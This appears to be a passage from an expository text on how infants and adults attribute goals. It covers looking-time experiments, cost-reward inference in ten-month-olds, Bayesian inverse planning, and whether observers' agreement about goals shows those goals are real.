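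Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, accept that infants may not attribute mental states. They compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers only to the road and the outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" also refers to the chicken's desire. They propose that infants begin with explanations of the first kind and later add beliefs and desires, which they need to explain why someone acts on a mistaken belief. They admit that the looking times can't rule out that infants attribute desires from the beginning.

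If this is right, people can attribute goals before they have any concept of wanting. That would also help explain why adults readily attribute goals to thermostats, which they don't believe have minds.

### Moving alone or varying the route

The jumping circle gave infants several cues at once, because it started to move by itself, changed direction and followed a path that fitted the barrier. Some psychologists thought that infants must see a thing move by itself, and so recognise it as an agent, before they will attribute a goal to it. Biro and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment that hid the source of the movement. The object flew in from off the screen along a curve like a thrown ball's. The barrier's height varied from trial to trial, and the object always just cleared it. When the barrier had gone, 9- and 12-month-olds still looked longer at the old curved path. In a control, the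 barrier hung in the air with room to go underneath. The object's height varied as before, but the infants formed no expectation about what it would do next. Variation therefore led infants to form an expectation only when it made the route efficient.

Biro and colleagues then made it obvious that the object did not move by itself. A yellow circle rolled in and hit a red one, which immediately flew over the barrier. The 42 infants, all about a year old, again looked longer at the old curved path when the barrier was no longer in the way. They seem to have attributed a goal to something that Rosenblueth and colleagues would have called passive, since all its energy came from the collision. But a person who throws a ball over a wall also adjusts the throw to the wall, so the infants might have attributed the goal to the yellow circle, although it moved in the same way each time, or to the two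 circles together. The looking times don't show which of these the infants treated as having the goal.

Self-propulsion still made a difference when the route was uninformative. In another experiment with 83 infants, the red circle first travelled in a straight line to a blue one, with no barrier. For half the infants, the red circle moved as soon as the yellow circle touched it. For the others, it waited half a second, so it seemed to start by itself. The tests showed the red circle jumping over a new barrier, bumping into it, or hopping along with no barrier. Infants who had seen the immediate start looked about equally long at all three. Those who had seen the delayed start looked longer at the hop with no barrier, but didn't distinguish between jumping and bumping.

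Biro and colleagues hadn't predicted this. They suggest that the infants considered two possible goals, reaching the blue circle and getting away from the yellow one. Jumping achieves the first, and bumping is at least consistent with the second. To test whether individual infants had settled on one goal, they calculated how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump, and than at the bump. The two differences correlated at 0.825, which they took to mean that infants accepted both goals. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both differences include the same hopping time. Even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.5.

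For younger infants, varying the route seems to matter more. Kamewari and colleagues had found that infants aged six and a half months attributed goals to a person and a humanoid robot but not to a moving box, which always took the same route. Csibra, in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes went round the left side of an obstacle and sometimes round the right. These infants treated the box as having a goal, and he concluded that variable behaviour is the most important behavioural cue. The box's route was also always efficient, so the experiment doesn't show that variation would be enough without efficiency.

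Infants use other cues too. Beier and Carey (2013) studied whether infants recognise agents by how things respond to one another. They concluded that infants use different mechanisms when watching two others interact and when something responds to them directly. Cues can also conflict. If one disc darts about unpredictably and another follows it at a constant speed, the first seems more alive because it appears to choose its own path, but only the second disc's path fits a goal.

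### What a goal is worth

People also judge how much an agent wants something. A person who walks across town for a banana but not for an apple probably prefers bananas. Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether babies reason like this before they can walk (*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, 2017). They showed infants an animated character that would jump some barriers to reach a companion but turned back from others.

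| Companion | Low barrier | Medium barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Jumps | Turns back | Not shown |
| Triangle | Not shown | Jumps | Turns back |

The character reached each companion equally often, so a baby who only counted visits would have no reason to expect a preference. Liu and colleagues assume that an infant sees the character as maximising

$$U = R - C ,$$

where $R$ is the reward of reaching the companion and $C$ is the cost of the jump. If staying put is worth 0, the character jumps when $R$ is greater than $C$. The four events then imply

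$$C_{\text{low}} < R_{\text{square}} < C_{\text{medium}} < R_{\text{triangle}} < C_{\text{high}} .$$

The infant needs to see the refusals as well as the jumps to infer that the character values the triangle more than the square. If the infant saw only the two successful jumps, the character could still value the square more, because those jumps don't show the highest barrier it would jump to reach the square.

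In the test, both companions were equally easy to reach. Liu and colleagues predicted that infants would look longer if the character chose the less valuable one. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different width, so that no single feature, such as jump height, could explain all the results.

| Obstacle | Infants | Average looking time, less valuable companion | Average looking time, more valuable companion |
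|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The differences were all in the same direction, but individual infants varied a great deal. In the ramp experiment, the average difference was about 4 seconds, while the standard deviations were 13 and 18 seconds. In the barrier experiment, Liu and colleagues predicted a difference but not its direction, so the other two experiments are stronger tests. They also publicly preregistered the design and analysis of the gap experiment.

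The experiments don't show what infants understand by cost. They might think of the effort the character feels, or only of the force needed to move it. All the costs were physical, so it is also unclear whether infants would give the same weight to a risk or a difficult decision.

### Planning in reverse

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a model of adult judgement in 2009, which they called *inverse planning*. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can reverse this with Bayes' rule, which in the version that Liu and colleagues use is

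$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid C, R)\, P(R, C) .$$

The left side is the probability of particular rewards and costs after the observer has seen the action $A$. The first factor on the right is the probability that a reasonable planner with those rewards and costs would take that action, and the second is the probability the observer gave those rewards and costs beforehand. Orseau and colleagues used similar mathematics to decide whether a system is an agent or a device, but here it describes how the person watching reasons.

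For example, suppose a figure in a maze is equally likely to be heading for A or B, and takes the most efficient step 80% of the time. It takes three steps that lead towards A and away from B. The probability of those steps is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ if its goal is A and $0.2^3 = 0.008$ if its goal is B, so the observer should be 98% sure that the goal is A. Now suppose a wall blocks the direct way to B, so that the same three steps also begin the shortest route to B. Both probabilities are then 0.512, and the observer should think A and B equally likely. The same movements are therefore evidence for A only when there is no wall.

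Baker and colleagues showed adults a figure moving through simple mazes and asked how likely it was to have each of several goals. They compared versions of the model in which the figure had a single fixed goal, could change its goal, or could have intermediate goals. They also tested a simple rule based only on the figure's latest movement. In their first experiment, the version with changeable goals matched people's judgements best.

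The maze example shows why assuming a fixed goal might fit people's judgements badly. If the figure takes three steps towards A and then three towards B, an observer who assumes one fixed goal is back at 50% for each. An observer who allows a 10% chance that the figure changes its goal before each step would be about 90% sure that it is now heading for B. Most people would probably agree with the second observer.

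Liu and colleagues applied the same framework to infants. They report that a model with both rewards and costs accounted for their results and several earlier ones, including those with the jumping circle, while none of the simpler models they tried accounted for all of them. This supports the idea that infants connect what an agent wants with what it will do to get it. But a model can predict infants' expectations without reproducing the steps by which infants form them, just as Dennett's chess player can predict a computer's move without knowing its program.

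In *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007), Csibra and Gergely add that nobody can infer a goal from an action without further assumptions. Inverse planning makes these assumptions explicit as a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each, and a standard of efficiency.

### How much of a goal infants recognise

Saying that infants attribute goals can overstate what the experiments show they understand. In a 1998 experiment, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy than when it went to the new place and took the same one. In *Goals and Targets*, Butterfill (2021) points out that the infants might have connected the hand with a toy without understanding what the person was trying to do with the toy. Grasping a teddy and pushing it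 away have the same *target*, the teddy, but different goals. Better evidence that infants understand goals comes from an experiment in which an adult offered a ball and then either dropped it, apparently by accident, or teasingly pulled it back. Nine-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, reacted differently to the two cases, even though the ball was the target in both.

The number of choices matters too. In 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found that infants of five and a half months who saw a self-propelled box approach the only object available formed no expectation about which object it would approach once a second was added. This is sensible, because approaching the only object there doesn't show that the box would prefer it to another.

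Measures of the same ability can also disagree. When adults watch someone reach for an object, their eyes usually arrive at the object before the hand does. Infants also look ahead, but mainly for actions they can perform themselves, and not when a mechanical claw replaces the hand. Yet infants who see a box vary its route look longer when the route becomes inefficient, even though they can't move the way the box does. Butterfill suggests that people may track goals through several distinct processes, and that different measures may reflect different processes.

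Experience seems to affect at least one of these processes. Researchers gave three-month-olds mittens that stuck to toys, which let them pick up objects before they could normally do so. Only infants who had played with the mittens then passed Woodward's test. Later experiments found that performing a new action helped infants more than only watching it. Csibra argues from the experiment with the varied box that infants' tendency to see goals does not come entirely from experience. This is compatible with the mitten results if a general tendency is present early and practice helps infants recognise particular actions.

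### Does agreement make an attribution true?

Heider and Simmel said they were not trying to find out whether their viewers were correct. The infant experiments don't test whether the infants were correct either. The infants expected the circle to take the straight path, but whether it did depended on which test the experimenters showed.

The agreement counts against the idea that people can see any goal they like in anything. The 33 students who saw living beings were not told to look for a fight, yet all of them saw one. When the film ran backwards, similar students with the same habits of interpretation told much more varied stories. Something in the order of the movements must therefore have limited what the first group saw.

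Agreement about goals does not show that goals are independent of observers. Every distant observer of Ashby's semaphore counts 36 patterns, but that count depends on their distance. People may agree about goals because they choose the same boundaries and variables, and their similar eyes and brains may explain those choices. The students in the film experiments were all women at American universities or colleges in the 1940s, and films they had already watched may have influenced the half of the second group who saw a love story. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the observers had little in common, like Dennett's Martians and the people they watch.

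Viewers' agreement also depended on the level of detail. They agreed that the triangles fought but not on why. They could agree about the fight even if no fact settles the reason for it.

A better test would stop the film halfway and ask viewers what will happen next. A viewer who thinks the large triangle wants to catch the disc would expect the triangle to follow the disc into a corner, and would often be right. This would show that attributing a goal helps predict the film. But the triangle was a piece of cardboard that moved only when people moved it, and they had planned the scene in advance.
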